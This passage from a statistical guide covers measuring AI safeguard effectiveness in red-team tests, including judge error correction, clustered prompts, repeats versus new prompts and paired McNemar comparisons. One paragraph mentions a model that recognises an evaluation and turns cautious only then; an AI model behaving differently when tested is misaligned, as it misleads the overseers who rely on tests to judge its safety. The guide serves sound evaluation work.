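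These rates are illustrative, and real ones are hard to measure. Measuring the rate against unsafe systems requires a positive control, a reference model that testers know can produce the harm. According to Kaur, developers often build such models but almost never publish how often their red teams succeed against them. The rate against safe systems is even harder to measure because testers need a model they already know is acceptable. Without both rates, readers can't tell whether a red team found nothing because the model was safe or because the team was ineffective.

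### When trials are not independent

The formulas above assume that trials are independent. Kaur's campaigns show how easily a tester can break this assumption. An expert who sends 100 messages, each shaped by the previous reply, has run one trial. A second trial needs a different person or random seed, with nothing carried over from the first. Counting every message as a trial would make the evidence look up to 100 times larger than it is.

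Prompts on a fixed list can also be related, because authors often write many versions of the same template. A system that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. The usual correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1) × rho, where m is the number of prompts per template and rho, the intraclass correlation, measures how alike the outcomes within a template are. With 25 prompts per template and a rho of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The company's 200 clean prompts would be equivalent to about 59 independent ones, and the upper bound would rise from 1.5% to roughly 5%.

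Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, show the same problem in comparisons between systems. They simulated eight equally good AI agents on 400 programming tasks, ten from each of 40 software projects. When the analysis treated the tasks as independent, it found at least one false difference between agents in 18.8% of simulations. This fell to 3.5% when the analysis used the project as the unit of analysis.

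Repeated responses to one prompt raise a similar difficulty. Kaur's example is Anthropic's 2023 report on Claude 2, which used 328 held-out prompts with five responses to each. Four prompts produced at least one response that scored as more harmful than a standard refusal. That gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts with at least one bad response. The count of four prompts doesn't show what share of responses were bad, which is closer to what users experience.

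A model that recognises a test is a more serious threat to the validity of a clean result. If it becomes cautious whenever it detects signs of an evaluation, thousands of safe responses may all have that same cause and provide little evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

Even when trials are perfectly independent, their results apply only to the kind of prompt tested. Kaur compared two popular benchmarks with 9,089 real queries to chatbots and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. But most of the real queries were ordinary use, so the comparison does not show whether the benchmarks resemble real attacks.

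### How judge errors multiply the trials

In every calculation so far, the judge has been right every time. Suppose instead that it catches 90% of breaches and wrongly flags 5% of safe responses. If the true breach rate is θ, the share of responses it flags is

0.90 × θ + 0.05 × (1 − θ) = 0.05 + 0.85 × θ

A safeguard that cuts the true breach rate from 2% to 1% then cuts the flagged rate from 6.7% to 5.85%. Based on the raw scores, it seems to remove only 13% of breaches when it actually removes half.

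Putting these flagged rates into the formula for trials per arm from the previous section shows the cost. The noise term rises from 0.0295 to 0.1176, about four times as much, because the false flags vary from run to run like any other count. The gap shrinks from 1 point to 0.85, so its square falls by 28%. Together they raise the requirement from about 2,300 trials per arm to about 12,800. The same judge does far less damage when breaches are common:

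| Judge | Trials per arm, 2% to 1% | Trials per arm, 40% to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 2,300 | 29 |
| Misses 10% of breaches | 2,600 | 34 |
| Flags 5% of safe responses | 10,500 | 36 |
| Both errors | 12,800 | 43 |

When breaches are rare, false flags cause nearly all the error in the measured breach rate. If 98% of responses are safe, a 5% false-flag rate produces almost three false alarms for every breach the judge catches. At that rate, even a perfectly safe system would collect about ten flags in 200 trials, so a result with no flags is practically impossible. Missed breaches matter less. If a judge that never raises false alarms catches 90% of breaches, the upper bound on the breach rate after 200 unflagged responses rises from 1.5% to about 1.7%.

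A 5% false-flag rate is not a pessimistic assumption. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four safety judges against human labels, on a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, and found that on average they did only slightly better than guessing. The sample was unusually hard to score because it contained only responses that another automated judge had already flagged. Plain refusals, which make up most of the responses in most tests, are easier to score.

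A person can remove the false alarms by reading every flagged response. In the 2%-to-1% case, the only scoring errors left would be missed breaches, and about 2,600 trials per arm would be enough. Reviewers would read about 320 flagged responses in total, and the company would run about 20,000 fewer trials. This works only if the reviewers are accurate and the judge misses the same share of breaches with and without the safeguard.

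### Correcting the rate with human labels

Where reading every flag is too expensive, testers can correct the rate statistically. They have people label a sample of responses, called a calibration set, and run the judge on the same responses. This gives estimates of the judge's catch rate and false-flag rate. The correction then reverses the equation above:

true rate = (flagged rate − false-flag rate) / (catch rate − false-flag rate)

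For a flagged rate of 6.7%, this gives (0.067 − 0.05) / 0.85, or 2%. The formula is called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on medical screening, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to language-model judges. The estimator removes the bias but does not restore the lost precision, because dividing the gap between two arms by 0.85 also divides its standard error by 0.85. The company would still need 12,800 trials per arm.

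*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tests the correction for judge errors by simulation. The simulated judge accepted 30% of wrong answers and rejected 10% of right ones. The researchers simulated 10,000 tests at each of 21 levels of true accuracy, and each test had 1,000 answers scored by the judge and 200 more labelled by people. The 95% intervals based on raw scores almost never contained the true accuracy, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time. But the number of human labels limits how precise the result can be. In one of the paper's examples, getting an interval narrower than ten points takes about 200 human labels, even with an unlimited number of judge-scored answers.

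An interval that wide is useless for a breach rate near 2%, and the false-flag rate is the important quantity to estimate precisely. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) derives how much a mistaken assumption about the judge distorts the estimated failure rate. At a true rate of 2%, an error in the false-flag rate shifts the estimate 49 times as much as an equal error in the catch rate.

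The testers might therefore do better to ignore the judge and calculate the breach rate from the human labels alone. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) works out when this is true. At a breach rate of 40%, the judge in the running example is worth using, since the correction needs only about 37% as many human labels as direct counting for the same precision. At 2%, the correction needs more than three times as many labels as direct counting. To break even at that rate, a judge that catches 90% of breaches could wrongly flag only about 1.4% of safe responses.

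Feng and colleagues' method is designed to certify that a failure rate is below a set limit. It estimates the judge's error rates from a small human-labelled set, uses them to convert the limit into a maximum flagged rate, and lowers that maximum to allow for uncertainty about the judge. They tested it on two collections of toxic comments and one of chatbot answers. It kept false certifications close to the intended 5% and outperformed human labels alone when the judge was good. It always did worse than a version given the judge's exact error rates, a difference they call the oracle gap.

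The gap can make a test nearly impossible to pass when breaches are rare. Suppose the company wants to certify a breach rate below 2% with 100 human labels and 10,000 judge-scored responses. With the judge described above, a 2% breach rate corresponds to a flagged rate of 6.7%, and the allowance for uncertainty lowers the pass mark to about 3%. The judge flags 5% of responses even from a perfectly safe system, so no system is likely to pass. A person who reads 149 responses and finds no breaches can certify the same limit without a judge.

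Prediction-powered inference uses the judge more cautiously. It starts from the human-labelled average and adjusts it with the judge's scores only to the extent that they correlate with the human labels, so a poor judge adds little but does little harm. By Shen and colleagues' variance formula for such estimates, unlimited scores from the example judge would reduce the human labels needed by about 73% at a breach rate of 40% and by about 23% at 2%.

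Shen and colleagues' method estimates the failure rate and the judge's error rates together, and keeps the error rates within a range that is plausible given the human labels. On toxic comments and chatbot answers, it reduced the average squared error by up to about 9% compared with the best existing methods. Grouping the responses by how confident the judge was, and estimating each group separately, reduced it by up to about 30%. The gains were largest when labels were scarce. These gains are useful, but a random sample of human labels still contains few breaches. Deliberately labelling more of the suspicious responses can help.

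### When the judge treats the two arms differently

A safeguard can change the judge's error rates as well as the breach rate. For example, a filter on incoming messages might block half of the prompts the chatbot would have refused anyway and none of the prompts that cause breaches. It prevents no breaches, so the true rate stays at 2%. But the blocked prompts now receive a fixed notice that the judge never wrongly flags, so the overall flagged rate falls from 6.7% to 4.25%, and the filter appears to have prevented over a third of the breaches. Correcting both flagged rates with the judge's error rates measured without the filter exaggerates the effect further. The formula gives 2% without the filter and −0.9% with it, which a tester would round to zero and report as a perfect safeguard.

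*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found a similar problem with real judges when comparing two language models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate, but one judge's raw scores put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval that excluded zero by a wide margin. The judge was much worse at scoring Gemma's answers than Qwen's, and the shared correction magnified the resulting error. Prediction-powered inference with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, about three times the true lead.

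Fiedler recommends publishing the judge's catch and false-flag rates for each model, with confidence intervals, and weakening the conclusion if the rates differ between models. For a safeguard test, that means labelling responses from both arms, which requires twice as many labels. His mathematics results show that this is prudent even when the judge seems consistent. In those results, the two models were nearly tied and the judges' error rates did not differ significantly between them, yet the shared correction still produced a clear winner.

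Error rates can also vary within an arm. Ameur and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which a judge recognised 84% of successes when the record of an agent's actions was short and 18% when it was long. In their own partly simulated comparison of four agents, a correction that used one fixed pair of error rates was off by up to 24.5 points and ranked the agents correctly in none of 250 attempts.

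They recommend a random audit instead, in which people check a random sample of the responses, each with a known probability of selection. The estimate starts from predictions based on the judge's scores, then adds the errors found in the audited responses, weighted up to represent the responses nobody checked. Because the sample is random, this corrects for the judge's mistakes on average, even if they follow a pattern nobody anticipated. In the same comparison, the audit kept the bias below 0.3 points. Its random error is larger, typically about two points in a separate stress test where people checked 12% of the responses. An error of that size is small enough to tell a 40% breach rate from a 10% one, but it is about twice the size of a drop from 2% to 1%.

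## Spread of difficulty: more prompts or more attempts per prompt

The formula for trials per arm assumes that every trial uses a fresh prompt. Good adversarial prompts are often scarce, because someone has to write each one and check that answering it would be harmful. Running a prompt again takes only computing time and another verdict from the judge. Testers with 50 prompts and a budget of 500 trials may therefore run each prompt ten times. The benefit of these repeats depends on how much the prompts vary in difficulty, which doesn't matter when each prompt runs only once.

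### Two sources of variance

Suppose the testers draw n prompts at random from a large pool and run each one K times. A single run of prompt i has variance p_i(1 − p_i), so the share of its K runs that end in a breach has variance p_i(1 − p_i)/K. Let W be the average of p_i(1 − p_i) over the pool. The testers may also happen to draw harder or easier prompts than average. The spread V, the variance of the breach probabilities, measures this second kind of luck. Repeats don't reduce it, because they use the same prompts. The two parts add, and averaging over n independent prompts divides their sum by n:

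variance of the estimated breach rate = (V + W/K) / n

V and W are linked. If m is the mean breach rate, V is the average of p_i² minus m², and W is m minus the average of p_i². The squares cancel when the two are added, so

V + W = m − m² = m(1 − m)

With one run per prompt, the variance is therefore m(1 − m)/n regardless of the spread. With repeated runs, the spread matters. In the earlier pool where every prompt has a breach probability of 0.4, V is zero, so ten runs per prompt cut the variance to a tenth. In the pool where 40% of the prompts always breach and the rest never do, W is zero, so a second run of each prompt only reproduces the first.

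The intraclass correlation, rho, is the share of the variance that comes from differences between prompts, V/(V + W). It is 0 for the first pool and 1 for the second, and it equals the correlation between two runs of the same prompt. Writing the variance in terms of rho gives

variance = m(1 − m)/(nK) × [1 + (K − 1) × rho]

The first factor is the variance that nK independent trials would have. The second is the design effect, the same divisor used in the previous section for prompts built from one template.

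For 50 prompts run ten times each with a rho of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the 500 trials give the same precision as 500/3.7, or about 135, independent trials. At a 40% breach rate, the standard error is 4.2 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for 500 different prompts run once each. More repeats would add little, because even unlimited runs of the 50 prompts can't give more precision than 50/0.3, or about 167, independent trials.

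### How much repetition can gain

Miller works through a case in which the prompts' probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. V is then 1/12 and W is 1/6, so rho is one third. Running each prompt twice cuts the variance by a third, four times by half, and six times by five ninths. Repetition can remove at most two thirds of the variance, because V remains. Doubling the number of prompts takes as many runs as running each prompt twice, but cuts the variance by half.

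In real tests, repeated attempts often help less than this. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 language models five times on each of 99 programming problems. Across the 14 models with comparable settings, rho lay between 0.59 and 0.95, with a median of 0.74. On average, a model either passed all five runs or failed all five on 80% of the problems. Unlimited repeats would have narrowed the confidence interval by 14% for the median model and by 23% for the most variable one. These figures come from a temperature of 0.3, at which models choose words less randomly than usual, so repeats would probably help more at ordinary settings.

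Safety tests show a similar pattern. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 plain harmful requests to four small open models, 20 times each, with different temperatures and random seeds. Depending on the model, 72% to 82% of the requests got the same verdict (refusal, partial compliance or full compliance) every time. Alotaibi and Ahmed estimate that the choice of harmful request accounted for 69% of the variance, on a log-odds scale, in whether an attempt got past the safeguards they tested. On the scale used here, that corresponds to a rho of about 0.5 when half of all attempts breach, and somewhat less when breaches are rare.

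The prompt also seems to matter more than the participant. In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), the variance on the log-odds scale was 3.67 between prompts and 0.43 between participants.

Even a lower rho greatly reduces the effective sample size when testers repeat each prompt many times. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when chatbots name individual people, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts. Its rho was only 0.26, but the design effect was 5.9, so the 2,400 answers gave as much information as 407 independent ones.

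Larsen nevertheless recommends repeating prompts, up to ten times when a test mixes temperatures. On one model, a single run matched the verdict based on many runs only 92.5% of the time. This is a good reason to repeat prompts when the aim is to find out which ones breach, or how well the safeguard holds up on a prompt when attackers try many times. Repeating matters much less for estimating an average breach rate, because the errors on individual prompts partly cancel and a new prompt gives more information than a second run of an old one.

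### Fixed prompts or a wider population

V belongs in the variance only if the prompts represent a larger pool. If a developer just wants to know whether a software update changed the chatbot's behaviour on the same 50 prompts as last month, the choice of prompts adds no uncertainty. The variance is then W/(nK), and more attempts per prompt can bring it as close to zero as needed.

In the example with 50 prompts and ten runs of each, the standard error is 1.8 points for those particular prompts and 4.2 points for the pool they came from. Treating the 500 trials as independent gives 2.2 points, which is too large for the fixed prompts and too small for the pool. Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern on programming problems, where pooling all the runs gave intervals about twice as wide as they should be for the fixed set and about half as wide as they should be for new problems. With intervals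 suited to new problems, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models in their ranking were too close to separate.

The company wants to know about attacks its users will send next year, so it needs the wider interval.

### When a new prompt costs more than a run

Let c_p be the cost of obtaining a new prompt and c_r the cost of one run, including the judge. A budget B then pays for B/(c_p + K × c_r) prompts. Substituting this for n gives

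variance = (V + W/K) × (c_p + K × c_r) / B

When the brackets are multiplied out, only two terms depend on K. One is V × K × c_r, which grows with each repeat because the money could have gone towards new prompts. The other is W × c_p/K, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, and since W/V is the same as (1 − rho)/rho, this happens at

K = √[(c_p / c_r) × (1 − rho) / rho]

If a new prompt costs 50 times as much as a run and rho is one third, the best K is √(50 × 2), or 10. Suppose the company pays $5 for each new prompt and $0.10 for each run, and has $1,500 to measure a breach rate of about 40%:

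| Runs per prompt | Prompts | Total trials | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 294 | 294 | 2.9 points |
| 3 | 283 | 849 | 2.2 points |
| 10 | 250 | 2,500 | 2.0 points |
| 30 | 187 | 5,610 | 2.1 points |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 2.9 points |

To get a standard error of 2.0 points with one run per prompt, the company would need about 625 prompts and would spend more than twice as much. The exact number of repeats matters little, though, because anything from 5 to 20 runs per prompt gives a standard error within 4% of the lowest. Zhou and colleagues similarly found that five runs per problem kept the interval width within 9% of the best, even if a new problem cost ten times more or less than they had assumed.

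If new prompts are free, c_p is zero and only the term that grows with K is left, so one run per prompt is best. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (Oyama, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) derives the same rule for a different statistic, the distance between two models' response probabilities. When prompts aren't free, one run per prompt remains best unless a new prompt costs more than 2 × rho/(1 − rho) runs. This threshold is one run at a rho of one third, six at 0.75 and 18 at 0.9.

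The same trade-off applies when comparing two arms. Detecting a drop from 40% to 35% takes nearly 1,500 prompts per arm with one run each. With ten runs per prompt and a rho of one third in both arms, it takes about 590 prompts per arm, but 5,900 trials per arm. These figures assume that each arm has its own prompts. Running the same prompts in both arms, which the next section covers, usually cancels part of V.

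### Estimating rho from a pilot

To choose K, the testers need a rough value for rho, which they can get from two runs per prompt but not from one. The chance that two runs of prompt i disagree is 2 × p_i(1 − p_i), so half the share of prompts with one breach and one safe response is an estimate of W. Suppose the company runs 100 prompts twice each, sees an overall breach rate of 40% and finds that 32 prompts gave mixed results. W is then about 0.16, V is 0.24 − 0.16 = 0.08, and rho is one third.

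Such estimates are rough. When Zhou and colleagues estimated rho from two or three runs on half of their problems and checked it against the other half, the average error was 0.09 to 0.11. Using all five runs reduced the error only to 0.08. Because the cost curve is flat, an error of that size does little harm to the choice of K.

More elaborate methods determine how to divide the budget between tasks and repeats. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, tested one on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, with 1,100 outputs for each of 16 model configurations. Its confidence intervals were narrower on average than those from uniform random sampling for 15 of the 16 configurations, and the median reduction was 30.6%. Uniform sampling would need about twice as many outputs to achieve the same reduction.

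A pilot can't help estimate rho if the test finds no breaches, because every prompt then has the same result and rho could have any value. Suppose 200 prompts are run ten times each and all 2,000 responses are safe. If rho were zero, the upper 95% bound on the breach rate would be 0.15%. If rho were 1, the bound would be 1.5%, the same as if each prompt had been run once. At a rho of 0.3, the 2,000 trials are equivalent to about 540 independent ones, which puts the bound near 0.55%. Kaur treats this adjustment as a rough approximation and prefers a statistical model in which breach probabilities vary between prompts. She asks developers to publish the number of responses per prompt together with rho, or an upper limit on it. Without a defensible limit, developers can safely claim only the 1.5% bound.

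### Prompts that share a request or a wrapping

The design effect also applies when red teams reword one harmful request many times. The request is then the group, and its rewordings take the place of repeated attempts.

*DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark of industrial maintenance advice, shows how large the loss can be. It has about 45 question variants for each underlying rule and a rho of about 0.90, which gives a design effect of about 40. Its roughly 5,000 questions provide as much information as about 130 independent ones. For a model that scores 75%, the margin of error grows from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points, and the benchmark can't distinguish its top three models.

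Testers can allow for this without estimating rho. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which social scientists developed for grouped data. For every pair of prompts in the same group, testers multiply the two prompts' deviations from the average score. They add up the products, divide by n², and add the result to the ordinary squared standard error to get the clustered one. Prompts that tend to breach together make the sum larger, while the products of unrelated prompts cancel out.

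Miller computed clustered and ordinary standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. MGSM, which has 250 school mathematics questions in ten languages each, is the closest of the three to a set of reworded requests. Its clustered error was 1.88 times the ordinary one, so its 2,500 questions gave about as much precision as 700 independent ones. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the ratio was 3.05, equivalent to about 1,030 independent questions. On RACE-H, which has only three or four questions per passage, the ratio was 1.10. In *evalci*, a software library for comparing evaluation results, Chandrahas (2026) attributes the threefold figure to repeated sampling of the same question, but it came from DROP, where different questions share a passage.

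The library uses another common method, resampling whole groups. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents that use software tools, did this for 201 tasks built from 47 templates. It drew templates at random with replacement, kept all the tasks from each one drawn, and repeated this 10,000 times to see how much the results varied. The 95% interval for one of its main findings, a 30.3-point gap between families of tasks, ran from 9.7 to 53.1. With only 47 independent templates, the estimate of even this large gap was imprecise.

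Rewordings are still worth more than exact repeats. With R requests, w wordings of each and K runs of each wording, the variance has three parts:

(variance between requests)/R + (variance between wordings)/(R × w) + W/(R × w × K)

A new wording shrinks the second and third parts, while rerunning an old wording shrinks only the third. If a new wording and another run take the same resources, testers should add requests first, then wordings, and repeat prompts last. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) tested a method that follows this order on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions. Differences between questions made up 80% of the variance, so the method used all the available questions before trying new prompt wordings. Asking each question three times instead gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error for the same budget.

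A single wrapping applied to many requests also creates a group, and a test can have both kinds at once. In the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark, Maple and colleagues combined 264 harmful requests with 12 attacks and analysed 11 of them, which makes 2,904 attacked prompts per model. Every prompt shares its request with ten others and its wrapping with 263 others. If the results are to hold for other requests and other attacks of the same kinds, the variance is

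(variance between requests)/264 + (variance between wrappings)/11 + (the rest)/2,904

As a made-up example, suppose that requests account for 30% of the variance in single trials and wrappings for only 5%. At the benchmark's average rate under attack of 18.65%, the standard error is 3.0 points, compared with 0.7 if all 2,904 trials were independent, so the trials give about as much precision as 170 independent ones. More than three quarters of the variance of the estimated average comes from the small number of wrappings. Adding 1,000 requests would therefore hardly help, while doubling the number of wrappings would cut the variance by well over a third.

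The wrappings' share can be much larger if a safeguard blocks some of them completely and does nothing against the rest. If the testers only want conclusions about those eleven attacks, the wrapping term disappears, as V did for a fixed set of prompts.

### Why lowering the temperature does not help

Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words. At zero, the model always picks the most likely next word, so repeated runs of a prompt give nearly the same response. W then falls almost to zero, which seems to improve precision with no downside.

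But V + W still equals m(1 − m). If the average breach rate m doesn't change, any drop in W raises V by the same amount, and more repeats can't reduce V. Suppose two equally common prompts have breach probabilities of 60% and 40%. In a simple model of a one-word answer, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.2 moves them to 88% and 12%, and at zero they reach 100% and 0%. The average stays at 50%, but V rises from 0.01 to 0.15 and then to 0.25.

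Miller makes the same point with the evenly spread probabilities. At a temperature of zero, half of those prompts always succeed and half always fail, so V triples from 1/12 to 1/4. Repeated attempts could have cut the variance to a third of its single-run value, but at zero temperature they can't reduce it.

Measurements on language models used as judges support this. In *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026) asked models to compare pairs of answers, using 48 wordings of the instructions. For one model, Qwen3.6-27B, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the variation between repeated calls from 0.354 to 0.006 but raised the variation between wordings from 0.011 to 0.054. An ordinary estimate of the variation between wordings, which didn't correct for the small number of calls, stayed at 0.055 and so did not show the increase.

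Lowering the temperature can also change the breach rate itself. In Miller's second example, the probabilities are spread evenly between one third and 1, and the average rises from 67% to 75% at temperature zero. When breaches are rare, the rate falls instead, which is more dangerous because the test understates the risk. If every prompt had a 10% chance of breaching, the same one-word model would never breach at temperature zero. Real responses are longer and less predictable. In Larsen's tests, the rate of full compliance was lowest at the highest temperature, perhaps because the answers were less coherent. Even at temperature zero, the verdict on 5% to 12% of requests changed between runs, partly because the computations are not exactly repeatable and partly because the judge was inconsistent.

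Testers can remove W for one-word answers without changing the temperature by reading the probability the model assigns to each answer. Red teams can rarely do this, since a breach depends on the whole response. Miller advises against changing the temperature to reduce variance. For the company, that means testing at the setting its customers will use.

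## Running the same prompts with and without the safeguard

The company ran the same 200 prompts with and without its classifier, but the formulas so far are for tests that use different prompts in each arm. Using the same prompts in both arms is called a paired design. It needs half as many prompts and is usually more precise. If the testers happen to pick unusually hard prompts, the breach rate rises in both arms, and much of the error cancels when they subtract one rate from the other.

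### How pairing reduces the variance

Let a_i be the probability that prompt i causes a breach without the safeguard, and b_i the probability with the safeguard. Their averages are a and b, as before. Each prompt runs once in each arm, and its outcome is 1 for a breach and 0 for a safe response. The variance of the difference between two quantities is the sum of their variances minus twice their covariance, which measures how much they rise and fall together.

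The model picks its words afresh in each run, so the prompt is the only thing that links the two outcomes. Their covariance therefore equals the covariance of the two breach probabilities, and averaging over n prompts gives

variance of the measured difference = [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b) − 2 × Cov(a_i, b_i)] / n

The first two terms are the same as for separate prompts, and the third is the reduction from pairing. Miller, who derives the same result for comparisons between models, calls this reduction "free" because it requires only a different calculation on the same data.

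Spread now matters even with one run per prompt. Suppose the baseline rate is 50% and the safeguard halves every breach probability. Then b_i is half of a_i, so twice the covariance equals the spread V, and the formula for the number of prompts becomes

prompts = 7.85 × (0.4375 − V) / 0.25²

| Breach probabilities without the safeguard | V | Prompts whose outcome differs between arms | Prompts needed |
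|---|---|---|---|
| All 50% | 0 | 50% | 55 |
| Spread evenly from 0% to 100% | 0.083 | 42% | 45 |
| Half always breach, half never do | 0.25 | 25% | 24 |

If each arm uses different prompts, all three cases need 55 prompts per arm, or 110 in total. In the last case, an exact test would need about 30 prompts instead of 24.

The company gains less from pairing. Its pilot suggested a V of about 0.08, and if the classifier stops three quarters of breaches on every prompt, the covariance between the two arms is only 0.02. Pairing then reduces the standard error from 4.1 to 3.8 percentage points. The covariance is small because a strong safeguard leaves few breaches in the protected arm.

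Pairing can even increase the variance. Suppose half the prompts breach 90% of the time and half 10%, and the safeguard blocks every attempt with the first half and none with the second. The prompts least likely to breach without the safeguard are then the most likely to breach with it, so the covariance is negative and the variance is 13% higher than the formula for separate prompts gives.

### McNemar's test

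The company's 200 pairs of outcomes might look like this:

| | Breach with classifier | Safe with classifier | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Breach without classifier** | 12 | 68 | 80 |
| **Safe without classifier** | 8 | 112 | 120 |
| **Total** | 20 | 180 | 200 |

The 124 prompts with the same outcome in both arms cancel out. The measured drop of 30 points comes entirely from the other 76, which statisticians call discordant pairs: (68 − 8)/200 = 0.30. If the classifier had no effect, a discordant pair would be equally likely to fall either way, like a coin toss. McNemar's test calculates how often a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as the one observed. With m discordant pairs, of which the smaller group has c, the two-sided probability is

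p = 2 × [C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, c)] / 2^m

where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j pairs from m, and any result above 1 counts as 1. For larger counts there is a shortcut: square the difference between the two groups and divide by their sum. Here that gives 60²/76, or 47.4, far above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. The software library by Chandrahas uses the exact version below 25 discordant pairs and an approximation above.

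*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how much pairing can matter. The researchers retrained a small reasoning model to be safer and checked whether it could still do mathematics. The original model solved 186 of 200 problems and one retrained version solved 176. Their results differed on 22 problems, of which the original solved 16 and the retrained version solved 6. McNemar's test, which uses the pairing, gives p = 0.052, against 0.088 for a test that ignores it.

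The number of discordant pairs limits what a test can detect, however many prompts it has. Even if every discordant pair favors the same condition, a test needs at least six for significance at the 5% level. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026), a study of AI agents' memory systems, compared two systems on 81 matched test conditions and found 17 discordant pairs, split 10 to 7. Only a split of 13 to 4 or wider would have been significant. The study concluded that the systems do not differ grossly, a weaker claim than that they are equally safe.

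The same test works for harmless prompts. *Blind, Not Weak* (2026) tested additions to the defences of models that read images, including a step that screens content a second time. It ran 200 harmless prompts through each pair of versions and lowered the significance level to 0.25% to account for making 20 comparisons. At that level, a significant result requires at least ten discordant pairs, and if there are exactly ten, all must go in the same direction. Ten comparisons were significant, eight of them for the second screening, the only addition with a significant safety benefit. Testing only harmful prompts would have missed the second screening's adverse effect on harmless ones.

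To plan a paired test, testers need to estimate only the share of prompts whose outcome differs between arms, which they can do with a pilot. The variance of a single pair's difference is this share minus the square of the expected effect. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) planned some of its comparisons from a similar figure: in its pilot, two configurations of an AI system gave different answers to 32.5% of mathematics problems. If outcomes differed on 32.5% of prompts, detecting a five-percentage-point effect would take about 1,000 prompts.

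### Removing the luck of the second run

Eight of the company's prompts breached only in the run with the classifier. A classifier that just blocks messages can't cause a breach, so the model happened to give a harmful answer in the second run and not in the first. The testers can remove this variation between runs by running the chatbot once per prompt without the classifier, saving each response, and checking whether the classifier would have blocked the prompt or the response. If the classifier blocks 60 of the 80 breaches, its catch rate is 75%, with a 95% interval from about 65% to 83%.

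This doesn't work for refusal training or a system prompt, which change the response itself. It also assumes that attackers would send the same prompts to the protected system.

*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) also used fixed texts to compare 33 filters and other detectors. Its jailbreak set has 6,406 prompts built from only 720 requests, so comparing two detectors on it requires Miller's standard error clustered by request, computed from the difference between the two detectors' scores on each prompt.

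### When the effect differs between prompts

Pairing cancels differences in difficulty, but a safeguard may also work much better on some prompts than on others. Let ω² be the variance of the effect, a_i − b_i, across prompts. Let W_a and W_b be the average run-to-run variances in the two arms, and K the number of runs per prompt in each arm. Miller's formula for the number of prompts is then

prompts = 7.85 × [ω² + (W_a + W_b)/K] / (a − b)²

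Repeated runs shrink only the second term in the square brackets. Suppose every prompt has a 50% breach probability without the safeguard. One safeguard halves each probability, and another blocks half the prompts completely and ignores the rest. Both reduce the average rate to 25%, but ω² is zero for the first and 0.0625 for the second. With 50 prompts, the standard errors are:

| Runs per prompt in each arm | Halves every probability | Blocks half the prompts |
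|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.4 points | 9.4 points |
| 10 | 3.0 points | 4.5 points |
| 100 | 0.9 points | 3.6 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | 3.5 points |

Running 500 different prompts once in each arm takes as many trials as running 50 prompts ten times, and gives a standard error of 3.0 points for both safeguards. For the safeguard that blocks half the prompts, more prompts are therefore better than more repeats. Reaching a standard error of 2 points for that safeguard takes more than 150 prompts, no matter how often each one runs. If the prompts also breached every time without the safeguard, repeats would not reduce the standard error.

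When the effect is instead similar across prompts, repeats are worth more than they are when measuring a single breach rate, because pairing has already removed most of the spread that repeats can't reduce. In the previous section, where a new prompt took as many resources as 50 runs, the best number of runs per prompt for one arm was ten. For the evenly spread prompts in the first table, with a safeguard that halves every breach probability, it is 20 in each arm.

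Miller gives an example with 198 questions and two models whose scores have a correlation of 0.5. Asking each question ten times instead of once lowers the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5. Unlimited repeats would lower it only to about 6.6.

### Evidence from language-model tests

In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) measured these variances for more than 100,000 pairs of models on tests with right and wrong answers. With one answer per question, the variance of a paired difference was usually about the same as the variance of one model's score, which is half of what separate question sets would give for two similar models. Most of the remaining variance came from the randomness of the answers, so averaging repeated answers helped considerably. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models near 50% accuracy had to differ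 by 11 points for a significant result without pairing or repeated answers. Either method lowered this to 8 points, and both together lowered it to between 2 and 4.

Wang's data contain no safety tests. Similar models tend to do poorly on the same questions, but a safeguard that stops some kinds of attack and misses others would leave more variance between prompts.

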